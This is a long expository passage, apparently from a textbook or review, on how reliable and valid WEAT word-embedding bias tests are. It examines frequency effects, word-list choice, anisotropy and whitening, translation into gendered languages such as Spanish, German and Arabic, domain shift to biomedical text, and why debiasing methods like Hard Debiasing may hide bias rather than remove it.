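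Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this often goes unnoticed in gender tests because *man* and *woman*, or *boy* and *girl*, are about equally common in most texts. Pleasant and unpleasant words may not be equally common.

The frequency of the target words also affects the measured bias. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) randomly shuffled the words of their training text, which destroyed any real association but kept each word's frequency the same. Frequent words still tended to lean male in vectors from both algorithms, and rare words still tended to lean female in GloVe. Since the shuffled text contained no stereotypes to learn, the lean came from the way the measure works.

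### Choosing words to get a result

An evaluator who wants a particular answer can look for words that produce it. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this with *door* and *curtain*, one word on each target list and one on each attribute list:

| Attributes | WEAT difference | $d$ | p-value | Which target leans male? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine* / *feminine* | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | *door* |
| *woman* / *man* | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | *curtain* |
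| *girlish* / *boyish* | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | *door*, but not significantly |

The effect sizes don't measure how strong the associations are. With one word on each target list, the standard deviation of the two scores is exactly half the gap between them, so dividing the gap by it always gives 2 or −2. (The toy example with four names used a slightly different standard deviation, which would give 1.41.) The p-values of zero are also an artefact. Two words can be split in only two ways, so if ties are counted, as May and colleagues do, the lowest possible p-value is 0.5 and none of these results is statistically significant. The direction does change, however, so whether *door* is more masculine than *curtain* depends on which words stand for masculinity.

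The last row also shows an easy way to get a pass. The permutation test is one-sided, so it detects only a positive difference. *Door* is closer to *boyish* than *curtain* is, but because the evaluator put *girlish* first, the difference is negative and the result is non-significant. Swapping two lists can therefore turn a fail into a pass, whether the lists are full-length or single words. Anyone reading a non-significant p-value also needs to check the sign and size of $d$.

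One-word lists are an extreme case, and the ten standard specifications are harder to manipulate because their words are fixed. That is a good reason to use them when comparing embeddings, but the words they fix are not necessarily the right ones.

### How consistent are the scores?

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, studied several of these questions together using methods from psychological testing. A measure is reliable if its results stay consistent when conditions that should not affect them change. The researchers trained embeddings on two Reddit forums and a collection of Wikipedia articles, using two algorithms. They trained each combination of text and algorithm 32 times with different random starting values, for 192 embeddings in all.

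Du and colleagues found that most words had acceptable test-retest reliability, meaning that their scores changed little when the embeddings were retrained. Scores for rare words were less reliable than scores for common ones, which matters for lists of names because some names are rare.

Next they compared three formulas for scoring a word against a gendered pair. The first was the difference of cosines that Zhang and colleagues had used. The second measured how far the word lies along the line between the two gendered words, and the third counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female. Consistency among the formulas was low for most words and most pairs, but their scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92 across words. The formulas therefore rank words fairly similarly from more male to more female, but a developer could not swap one for another and expect the same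 score.

Finally, they checked whether the words on a list behave alike, which psychologists call internal consistency. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is higher when the items' scores rise and fall together, and 0.7 is a common minimum. Most lists reached it, as did the set of 23 gendered pairs. But WEAT's mathematics words had high internal consistency in vectors from a science forum and low, erratic values in vectors from a history forum. A list that works in one subject area may therefore fail in another, even in the same language.

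The good result for the 23 pairs seems to conflict with the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. But alpha also rises with the number of items. By the standard formula, 23 items with an average correlation of only 0.1 have an alpha of

$$\frac{23 \times 0.1}{1 + 22 \times 0.1} \approx 0.72$$

A large set of gendered pairs can therefore give a stable average even when any two of them often give different results. This is a reason to use long lists, but it doesn't show that a test with only a few words on each side is reliable.

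### The same words in seven models

Even with the same words, the verdict can depend on the model. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran the ten standard tests on seven models. GloVe and word2vec store one vector per word. The other five are language models, which compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in, so Ono and colleagues averaged the vectors from up to 20 sentences to get one for each word.

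The table gives the results for WEAT 8, which compares science and arts words by their association with male and female terms. The two SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further to spread the vectors of different sentences apart. The columns headed "after" give the results after a correction called whitening.

| Model | Average cosine of random vectors | $d$ before | p before | $d$ after | p after |
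|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.010 | 0.59 | 0.126 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 1.09 | 0.009 | 0.94 | 0.028 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.128 | 0.98 | 0.019 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.70 | 0.086 |
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.174 | 1.15 | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.711 | 0.50 | 0.166 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | −0.54 | 0.853 | 0.81 | 0.053 |

Before the correction, only word2vec and GloVe fail the test at the 5% level. All five language models pass, and in two of them science leans female.

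Two embeddings from the same algorithm can also get different results. Ono and colleagues used a GloVe embedding with 100 numbers per word, trained on much less text than the 300-number embedding that Caliskan and colleagues used. On WEAT 10, which compares young and old people's names, the smaller embedding had a $d$ of 0.75, which was not significant, compared with 1.21 for the larger one. A pass therefore applies only to the specific embedding tested, not to GloVe in general.

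### Vectors in a narrow cone

The first column of numbers in the table shows a possible reason why the models differ. If vectors point in all directions about equally, the average cosine between two random ones is near 0. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the average is 0.997. Nearly all of its vectors point in almost the same direction, so even unrelated words look almost identical by cosine. This is called anisotropy.

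Crowding can distort WEAT when it affects some of the words more than others. A few directions with a very large spread can then dominate the cosines and hide differences in the other directions. If crowding instead raised every cosine by the same amount, the increase would disappear when WEAT subtracts one average from the other.

Whitening removes the crowding in two steps. It first subtracts the average vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ from every vector, then rescales the space so that the vectors are equally spread out in every direction:

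$$\mathbf{z} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (15, 0.5) and (15, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.998. If the average of all vectors in the space is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.98. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. The cosine was high before this step because the first coordinate, which the vectors share, was much larger than the second, where they differ.

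Ono and colleagues estimated the average and the spread for each model from Wikipedia text, then repeated the tests. Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 were significant only before whitening, 10 were significant only after it, and 48 stayed on the same side of the 5% threshold. Eight of the 12 that lost significance were tests of race. For example, the smaller GloVe embedding's score on WEAT 3, which compares European American and African American names, fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

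Scores sometimes changed a lot without crossing the significance threshold. On WEAT 8, GPT-2's score moved from −0.54 to 0.81, reversing the apparent direction of the stereotype. This still counts as a stable result because neither score is significant, although the second only just misses, with a p-value of 0.0525.

GPT-2's result on WEAT 2 gives some reason to distrust the uncorrected scores. Before whitening, $d$ was −0.87, as if weapons were more pleasant than musical instruments. Because the test is one-sided, the p-value was 0.9993 and GPT-2 passed. After whitening, $d$ was 1.05 and highly significant. The association of instruments with pleasantness is one of the best-established findings in this field, so its absence before whitening more likely reflects the geometry of the space than anything GPT-2 had learned about weapons.

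### Is the whitened score the true one?

Whitening is itself a choice, and it does not reveal a true amount of bias. The case for it is strongest where the crowding is worst. Ono and colleagues compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. On one standard set of ratings, whitening raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.26 to 0.62, so its cosines reflected meaning much better.

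Whitening brought no such gain for word2vec, which had almost no crowding before. Its correlation fell slightly on that set, from 0.69 to 0.66, and rose slightly on another. Yet whitening removed three of its significant results, including both gender tests that compare school subjects. On WEAT 7, which compares mathematics with the arts, $d$ dropped from 0.97 to 0.09. Nothing in the similarity ratings suggests that the lower score is more accurate. A developer who whitened the vectors and announced that the stereotype had gone would be reporting a change in the measurement, and an application that still used the original vectors would behave as it did before.

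More crowding doesn't mean whitening will matter more, either. RoBERTa is far more crowded than word2vec, but whitening moved only one of its ten results across the significance threshold, compared with three for word2vec. Ono and colleagues did not test whether the scores would change with text other than Wikipedia, or with a different value for a constant that keeps the calculation stable. They recommend reporting results with and without whitening, and warn against citing the associations that disappeared as evidence that models are less biased.

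### Sentence templates in older language models

Testing language models involves further choices, because a word needs a sentence around it. Researchers usually put the word into a bland template such as "This is the ...", assuming that the template adds no meaning of its own. Much of this research dates from 2021 and 2022 and concerns models that newer ones have long since replaced, so it is mainly of historical interest.

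In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested whether sentence templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random sets of ten job titles each from female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped occupations and scored them with different templates. If the templates were interchangeable, sets that scored high on one would also score high on another, but the scores from some templates had very weak or even negative correlations. Scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates use the same words.

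The outcome also depended on which vector Delobelle and colleagues extracted. BERT puts a special marker at the start of its input, and researchers often used the marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Scores were more consistent across templates when the vector came from the job title or gendered word itself.

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, compared four methods on five language models and found that seemingly minor decisions greatly affected the results. Using first names instead of group terms such as *woman* could change the outcome, as could using templates instead of real sentences from Reddit. Some discrepancies between published results came from a programming error. The code May and colleagues used for ELMo, an early language model, retrieved vectors for characters instead of words, and a later study built on that code. After Husse and Spitz corrected for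 such errors, the published results agreed more closely.

### Reliability and validity

A developer could avoid most of this variation by fixing the word list, formula, vector file and whitening rule in advance. The effect size would then be the same on every run, but that would not make the test valid, because a valid test must measure what the developer says it measures. WEAT 6 can give the same $d$ every time without providing any information about *nurse*. Du and colleagues, who studied reliability in most detail, state that they did not address validity.

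To check validity, Zhang and colleagues scored 26 animal words that specify a sex, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, and so have a known right answer. With *she* and *he* as the gendered pair, the difference of cosines got 20 of the 26 right (kappa = 0.54). Some errors may be due to words like *lion*, which can refer to either sex.

They repeated the check with 58 words for traits that psychologists in the 1970s had classed as desirable in men or in women, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*. Agreement with this classification was 0.35 for *she* and *he*, and 0.07 for *woman* and *man*. These low values are harder to interpret than those for the animals, because the stereotypes may have changed since the 1970s or may seldom appear near these particular words. But a developer who used only *woman* and *man* would have had almost no chance of detecting those stereotypes, no matter how often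 the test gave the same result.

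## Does a word list keep its meaning in another language or subject area?

The ten standard specifications consist of English words, and some concern American social groups. Researchers have translated the lists into other languages and run them on specialised English text. Either step can change what the test measures, so a pass in Spanish or medical English may not mean the same thing as a pass on an English web crawl.

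### Nouns that have a gender

In Spanish, Italian, German and Arabic, nouns for things have a grammatical gender. This gender is mostly arbitrary, so the word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German. Articles and adjectives change form to agree with the noun, and embedding algorithms learn a noun's vector from the words around it. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) gives the example of two Italian nouns with similar meanings. *Viaggio* (journey, masculine) occurs with *lungo* (long), while *gita* (trip, feminine) occurs with *lunga*. This difference in context makes their vectors less similar.

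Gonen and colleagues measured the effect with 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things. In Italian, pairs with the same grammatical gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442, and pairs with different genders averaged 0.385, a gap of 0.057. The English translations of those pairs had a gap of only 0.009. In German the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 for the English translations.

Grammatical gender also moves nouns closer to words for men or women. The cosine of *secolo* (century, masculine) with *lui* (he) is 0.073 higher than its cosine with *lei* (she), while for *zuppa* (soup, feminine) it is 0.079 lower. In English, the same difference is 0.06 for *manager* and −0.10 for *nurse*, so by this measure the Italian word for century leans male slightly more than *manager* does.

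The effect of grammatical gender on a WEAT score depends on how masculine and feminine nouns are distributed across the lists. Suppose grammar alone adds 0.07 to the score of every masculine noun and subtracts 0.08 from every feminine one. If all eight science nouns and all eight arts nouns are feminine, both averages fall by 0.08 and the difference between them stays the same. If two of the science nouns are masculine, the science average falls by only 0.0425. Science then scores 0.0375 more male relative to arts, although no stereotype is involved. If the two masculine nouns were on the arts list instead, they would hide a real difference of that size.

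In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) measured both effects in word vectors trained on film subtitles. The career and family test gave a significant result in English and Dutch, but not in German or Spanish. However, comparing masculine with feminine nouns for objects, such as the sun and the moon, gave an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2. Someone who ran only the career and family test would have concluded that gender had little influence on the German and Spanish vectors.

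McCurdy and Serbetçi then tested career and family nouns of one grammatical gender at a time. The difference between career and family vanished among masculine nouns but was larger among feminine nouns, where it was significant in German. The overall result therefore depended partly on the grammatical gender of the chosen nouns. The embeddings were trained on fewer than three million words per language, so the exact size of these differences may not hold for embeddings trained on more text.

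### Rebuilding the Spanish lists

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wanted to test Spanish embeddings, but found that an existing set of translated lists followed the English too literally. The lists still included names such as *Amy*, which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class, so a test with those names would measure class as well as gender. The translators had also translated *firearms* as *arma de fuego*, which is correct but not the usual term. Because it is three words long, it is missing from a vocabulary of single words, and the test has to leave it out.

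Grammatical gender was a problem for the Spanish science and arts lists. Almost all the nouns on both were feminine, including *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel), but the few masculine ones could shift the result in either direction. A user might have reported a stereotype that came from grammar, or missed a real one.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the abstract nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific), and put both forms on the list. This balances the genders but creates two problems. Many of the new words, such as *escultor* and *escultora*, are names for people, so the test is now more about sculptors than sculpture. The new list also gives *actora* as the feminine of *actor*, although the usual word is *actriz*.

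Balancing has another drawback. It removes the effect of grammar from the difference between the averages, but not from the spread by which WEAT divides. Suppose science and arts words really differ by 0.05, and the scores within each list have a standard deviation of 0.04. The effect size $d$ is then about 1.06. If half the words on each list are masculine and half feminine, and grammar moves each score up or down by 0.075, the difference is still 0.05 but $d$ falls to about 0.56. Using the same pass threshold for English and Spanish would therefore make it easier for the Spanish embedding to pass.

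Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also needed a test for bias against migrants because one of their applications detected hate speech, and none of the standard specifications covers that bias. They compared 15 names such as *Agustina* and *Joaquín* with 20 such as *Britney*, *Brayan* and *Yeison*, using pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. The names came from a 2013 study by Salamanca and Pereira, in which 40 people with higher education ranked 60 names by social class. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reasoned that class is closely correlated with being a migrant. The test therefore cannot separate hostility to migrants from contempt for poorer people.

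### Subtracting the grammar

Researchers have tried to remove grammatical gender from the measurement instead of changing the lists. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) distinguishes a direction for grammatical gender in Spanish vectors from a direction for the difference between men and women. It then removes the part of the second direction that overlaps with the first.

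A single direction may not capture all of grammatical gender, however. Gonen and colleagues used an English debiasing method to remove each Italian noun's component along a gender direction. Every noun then scored zero in that direction, but the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs fell only from 0.057 to 0.049. They got better results by changing the text before training the vectors, either putting the words around each noun into one gender or reducing them to their dictionary forms.

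The problem also affects language models. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) placed about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things in neutral sentence templates. They found that subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one isolated grammatical gender better than two more elaborate methods. They also criticise recent multilingual bias tests, including one that covers 30 European languages, for treating grammatical and social gender as the same thing.

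Grammatical gender and cultural associations are sometimes hard to separate, even in principle. Xiao and Li note that Spanish literature often associates *luna* (moon, feminine) with softness and *sol* (sun, masculine) with strength. Removing grammatical gender from the vectors for those words could also remove part of a cultural association.

### German study choices

Two research groups translated the mathematics and science tests, WEAT 7 and WEAT 8, into German. One translated *dance* as the verb *tanzen* and the other as the noun *Tanz*, and neither found a significant gender difference. A user could easily conclude from these results that German embeddings do not associate fields of study with men or women.

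Kurpicz-Briki showed in 2020 that this conclusion was wrong, using lists based on Swiss students' choices of subject. Another list was based on historical beliefs that men are rational and women emotional. In 2024, *Evaluating Labor Market Biases Reflected in German Word Embeddings* (Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki) added lists from a workshop with German speakers who worked in personnel management, machine learning, law and non-governmental organisations. The table gives results for fastText, which stores one vector per word, and for a German version of the language model BERT.

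| What the list compares | fastText $d$ | p | German BERT $d$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics / arts, by gender (translated) | 0.23 | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.594 |
| Science / arts, by gender (translated) | 0.11 | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.98 |
| Study choices, by gender | 1.74 | <0.001 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Rationality / emotionality, by gender | 1.43 | 0.002 | 0.98 | <0.001 |
| Hobbies, by gender | 1.46 | 0.003 | 1.11 | <0.001 |
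| Productivity, by age | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.99 | <0.001 |

The same fastText vectors score 0.11 on the test with the translated word lists for science and the arts, but 1.74 with lists of the subjects that Swiss men and women actually choose. The vectors evidently contain strong associations between gender and field of study that the translated lists did not detect.

A list written locally may still not work. The workshop's list on immigration gave no significant result in either model. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki suspect that its two attribute lists, "traditionalists" and "communicators", were not real opposites. German job titles cause another difficulty. The feminine form usually adds *-in*, and an earlier study found that this ending distorted the associations.

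The results also do not show that the stereotypes are uniquely German. Rankwiler and Kurpicz-Briki did not translate the new lists into other languages, and English vectors might score just as high on translated lists.

### What Arabic loses in translation

Lauscher and colleagues machine-translated the lists into Arabic, and a native speaker then corrected them. For a word such as *engineer*, they included both masculine and feminine forms. They dropped the five tests that use personal names, because names are difficult to translate and three of the tests concern African Americans. One of the five was WEAT 6, on careers and family, which had the highest effect size in English. General words for men and women could have replaced the names in that test, but without it, a developer who ran the Arabic set would learn nothing about that stereotype.

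Lauscher and colleagues also omitted the test on mental and physical disease for the ready-made embeddings, which contained less than 20% of the test's words. Most of those embeddings showed no significant gender bias on the two remaining gender tests, but this is weak evidence that they have none. One set of Twitter vectors had a $d$ of −0.98 for science against the arts, with science leaning female. In news vectors that the researchers trained themselves, effects of 0.92 to 0.97 in the expected direction were significant.

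The amount of training text also mattered. The mathematics and arts test was never significant with 300,000 news sentences from a single year, but with a million it was significant for 2009, 2015 and 2017. A developer with little text could therefore pass the test because the vectors were too poor to show the association.

Lauscher and colleagues report that clustering showed implicit gender bias in most of the embedding spaces, even where the WEAT result was not significant. But the targets in the published specification are mathematics and arts words, and any decent embedding separates those two topics. The clustering result is therefore weak evidence of gender bias, just as the non-significant WEAT scores are weak evidence that there is none.

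### Caste and religion in Hindi

The standard lists leave out whole social divisions that matter for Indian languages. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated a large body of text in ten Indian languages for training language models. To check the Hindi text for bias, they trained fastText vectors on it and wrote lists of 18 to 20 terms for caste, religion, region, race and gender.

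Effect sizes for caste ranged from 0.56 to 1.09, depending on the style of the text. In the religion test, which compared Hindu with Muslim terms, they reached 1.30 in textbooks, 1.39 in blog posts and 1.73 in how-to articles. The ten standard tests measure neither, so a developer who ran them all could not have claimed that the text was free of stereotypes about Muslims or lower castes.

The association for region was weaker, and it ran in the opposite direction in translated text. Manoj and colleagues take this reversal as a sign of less bias, but a negative score is also a difference between groups, and its size matters as much as a positive score's.

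A test that covers the right social division can still mismeasure bias if it uses foreign names. *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022) compared Indian and American names in a test of gender bias on two multilingual language models, and the test detected the bias correctly only with Indian names.

Lists made for Hindi do not necessarily suit other languages used in India either. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) reports that biases against Muslims and lower castes were strong in Hindi embeddings. In Bengali, Urdu, Punjabi, Marathi, Telugu and English, most of these biases were not significant, and in Urdu the gender association was reversed. It is not possible to tell from the scores alone whether the stereotypes are weaker in those languages or the lists fit them less well.

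### From news to medical research

A list can also change its meaning between subject areas within English. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, tested vectors trained on news, Twitter posts, biomedical research from PubMed, and GAP, a sample of Wikipedia with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. They used the career, mathematics and science lists from WEAT and added two comparisons from later research. The table gives $d$, with the p-value in brackets. The PubMed vectors come in two versions, one trained with a narrow window of surrounding words and the other with a wide window.

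| Comparison, by gender | Google News | Twitter | PubMed, narrow window | PubMed, wide window | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | 1.37 (0.0012) | 1.31 (0.0029) | −0.42 (0.7947) | 0.67 (0.0962) | 1.44 (0.0015) |
| Mathematics / arts | 1.02 (0.0173) | 0.65 (0.1035) | −1.40 (0.9996) | −1.20 (0.9966) | 1.04 (0.0957) |
| Science / arts | 1.25 (0.0044) | 0.74 (0.0715) | −0.98 (0.9797) | −0.37 (0.7670) | 0.71 (0.1434) |
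| Intelligence / appearance | 0.98 (0.0001) | 0.37 (0.1003) | 0.18 (0.2653) | 0.36 (0.0848) | −0.64 (0.9988) |
| Strength / weakness | 0.89 (0.0059) | 0.20 (0.2971) | 0.48 (0.0968) | 0.72 (0.0237) | 0.77 (0.0018) |

The news vectors fail all five tests at the 5% level. The PubMed vectors pass all five with the narrow window and fail only one with the wide window, and Chaloner and Maldonado conclude that they show the least gender bias. But mathematics leans female in the PubMed vectors, and its $d$ of −1.40 is further from zero than the 1.02 in Google News, where mathematics leans male. The test is one-sided, so it counts this as a pass, and a user who looked only for significant results would have missed one of the strongest associations in the table. With the two target lists swapped, the p-value would be about 0.0004.

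The PubMed vectors lack only one word from all the lists, so missing words don't explain their scores. Missing words do help to explain the scores for GAP, which has a vocabulary of only 7,400 words. GAP had only two of the eight mathematics words, and it passed that test with a $d$ of 1.04, even though Google News failed it with a lower $d$ of 1.02. For intelligence and appearance, GAP had 4 of the 25 words on one list and 7 of 25 on the other.

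A word can also be present with another meaning. *Calculus* is on the mathematics list, but in medicine it means a kidney stone or the tartar on teeth. *Novel* is on the arts list, but researchers often use it to describe a new method. Chaloner and Maldonado did not test how much such words affected the scores, and checking that the words are in the vocabulary would not reveal the problem.

Scientific papers may also contain less stereotyping, since they say little about careers or marriage. But Chaloner and Maldonado point to research showing that more clinical studies involve men than women, that male and female patients report pain differently, and that male and female practitioners differ in how they record and understand those reports. They suggest that biomedical text may express gender bias in ways the standard word lists cannot detect.

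They therefore looked for biased words that nobody had listed. They sorted each vocabulary into clusters of similar words, 3,000 of them for PubMed, and ran WEAT on the most male-leaning and most female-leaning words in each cluster. Every cluster in every embedding gave a p-value below 0.001, and the average $d$ for PubMed was 1.88, close to the 1.89 for Google News.

These figures do not show that PubMed is as biased as the news. The words were those with the highest and lowest scores in each cluster, so no other way of dividing them could give a larger difference, and the p-value had to be as low as possible. The effect size is inflated for the same reason. An average PubMed cluster has about 730 words. If their scores were random draws from a normal curve, the top 20 and bottom 20 would give a $d$ of about 1.98. Swinger and colleagues had avoided this problem with their random rotations.

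The clusters' contents are more informative than the scores, but many of the words are not stereotypes. One PubMed cluster has *spermatocystitis*, an inflammation of a male organ, on its male side and *endosalpingitis*, an inflammation of a female organ, on its female side. Chaloner and Maldonado acknowledge that the clusters mix harmless words with harmful ones. It is still unknown, for example, whether the PubMed vectors associate women's pain with exaggeration. The five list-based tests could not have shown this, because none of their lists includes the word *pain*.

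## Does a stereotype survive debiasing that passes the test?

A developer whose embedding fails WEAT can try debiasing it, which means changing the vectors or their training text to lower a bias score. The best-known method removes a single direction from the space. The embedding can then pass a test on related words even though the stereotype remains in the other directions.

### Deleting a direction

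Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced the debiasing method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), after finding the title's analogy in the Google News vectors. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words have other meanings (*man* can also mean humankind), but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They treated this as the gender direction and removed it from the vectors of words they considered gender-neutral.

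Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing*, developed a version called General Bias Direction Debiasing (GBDD), which doesn't need matched pairs. It subtracts every word in the second target list from every word in the first, so two lists of eight words give 64 differences:

$$\mathbf{b}_{ij} = \mathbf{t}_1^i - \mathbf{t}_2^j$$

The next step is to stack the differences as rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors extends furthest. The first of these, scaled to length 1, is the bias direction $\mathbf{b}$. GBDD then subtracts from each word vector $\mathbf{x}$ its component along $\mathbf{b}$:

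$$\mathrm{GBDD}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{b} \rangle\, \mathbf{b}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. For example, if $\mathbf{b}$ is (1, 0, 0), the vector (−0.28, 0.96, 0) becomes (0, 0.96, 0).

GBDD changes every word vector, and so does an earlier, simpler projection that Dev and Phillips proposed in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019). They expected little loss of meaning, because the vectors keep 299 of their 300 dimensions. Hard Debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, exempts words that are gendered by definition, such as *queen*. They chose 218 of these with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to find more, for a total of 6,449 in a vocabulary of three million. Hard Debiasing also adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

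The first results were encouraging. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for *she* and *he* and showed each to ten crowd workers. The share of analogies that most workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. The embedding's answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to ..." changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

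### Why the score falls but the neighbours stay

A small example with invented vectors shows how a stereotype can survive debiasing. The gender direction is (1, 0, 0), with *he* at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and *she* at (−0.6, 0, 0.8). *Nurse* is at (−0.28, 0.96, 0) and *receptionist* is at (−0.28, 0.768, 0.576). Hard Debiasing sets the first coordinate of both job vectors to zero and rescales the vectors to length 1.

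| Cosine similarity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* and *he* | −0.17 | 0 |
| *nurse* and *she* | 0.17 | 0 |
| *receptionist* and *he* | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| *receptionist* and *she* | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| *nurse* and *receptionist* | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Both jobs are now equally close to *he* and *she*, so a test that uses those words as attributes gives a difference of zero. But *nurse* and *receptionist* are almost as close to each other as before, because most of their similarity came from the other two coordinates.

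The gender component is small in real embeddings too. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that 327 occupations in the Google News vectors had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. For two occupations with that value, the gender direction contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006, to their similarity, so deleting the gender component leaves most neighbourhoods nearly intact.

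Some similarities between gender-neutral words depend heavily on gender, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. They calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. After debiasing, *receptionist* dropped out of the five occupations closest to *softball* as opposed to *football*, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* moved up. Hard Debiasing therefore removed some indirect bias, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had no ground truth for measuring how much remained.

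The effect on WEAT depends on how well the deleted direction matches $\mathbf{g}$, the difference between the attribute averages, which is the only direction the test measures. If we ignore small changes in vector length, deleting $\mathbf{b}$ from every word changes the WEAT difference to

$$(\bar{\mathbf{t}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{t}}_2)\cdot\mathbf{g} \;-\; \big[(\bar{\mathbf{t}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{t}}_2)\cdot\mathbf{b}\big]\,(\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

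If $\mathbf{b}$ points along $\mathbf{g}$, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. Otherwise, some of the difference can remain. Dev and Phillips compared a gender direction based on word pairs such as *he* and *she* with one based on ten common male and ten common female first names. The cosine between the two directions was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees. Deleting the first direction would leave the second with $\sqrt{1 - 0.809^2}$, or about 59%, of its length. An embedding could then pass a test that represents gender with pronouns and fail the same test with names.

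### Can an algorithm still sort the words?

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked how much gender bias remained in two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after Hard Debiasing. The other was GN-GloVe, whose developers had changed the GloVe algorithm to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector, which users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg compared these with the original Google News vectors and with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text as GN-GloVe.

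For each embedding, *Lipstick on a Pig* starts with the 50,000 most frequent words and removes any with capital letters, digits or punctuation, along with words gendered by definition, such as *mother*. This leaves 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. Using the original, biased vectors, the paper then scores each word by its component along the difference between *he* and *she*. The 500 most male words in Google News include *rookie*, *burly* and *hero*, and the 500 most female include *petite*, *sassy* and *breastfeeding*.

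A clustering algorithm then divided these 1,000 words into two groups without information about which way they had leaned. In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 words with the strongest lean, then used it to predict the original lean of the other 4,000. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in either experiment.

| | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
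|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original lean with share of male neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last two rows concern each word's nearest neighbours. *Nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it can still be close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which also leaned female before debiasing. So a word's original lean still predicted its neighbours' original lean. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the debiasing methods are "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

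Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues, but in the mathematics and science tests they used first names in place of words such as *girl* and *brother*, which the debiasing handles well. All three associations were still significant at the 5% level in both embeddings. In the debiased Google News vectors, the p-value was 0.00016 for mathematics versus the arts and 0.0467 for science versus the arts. Hard Debiasing had removed the gender-direction component from neutral words, so their association with the names had to come from other directions. The paper reports only p-values, which don't show how much the associations had weakened.

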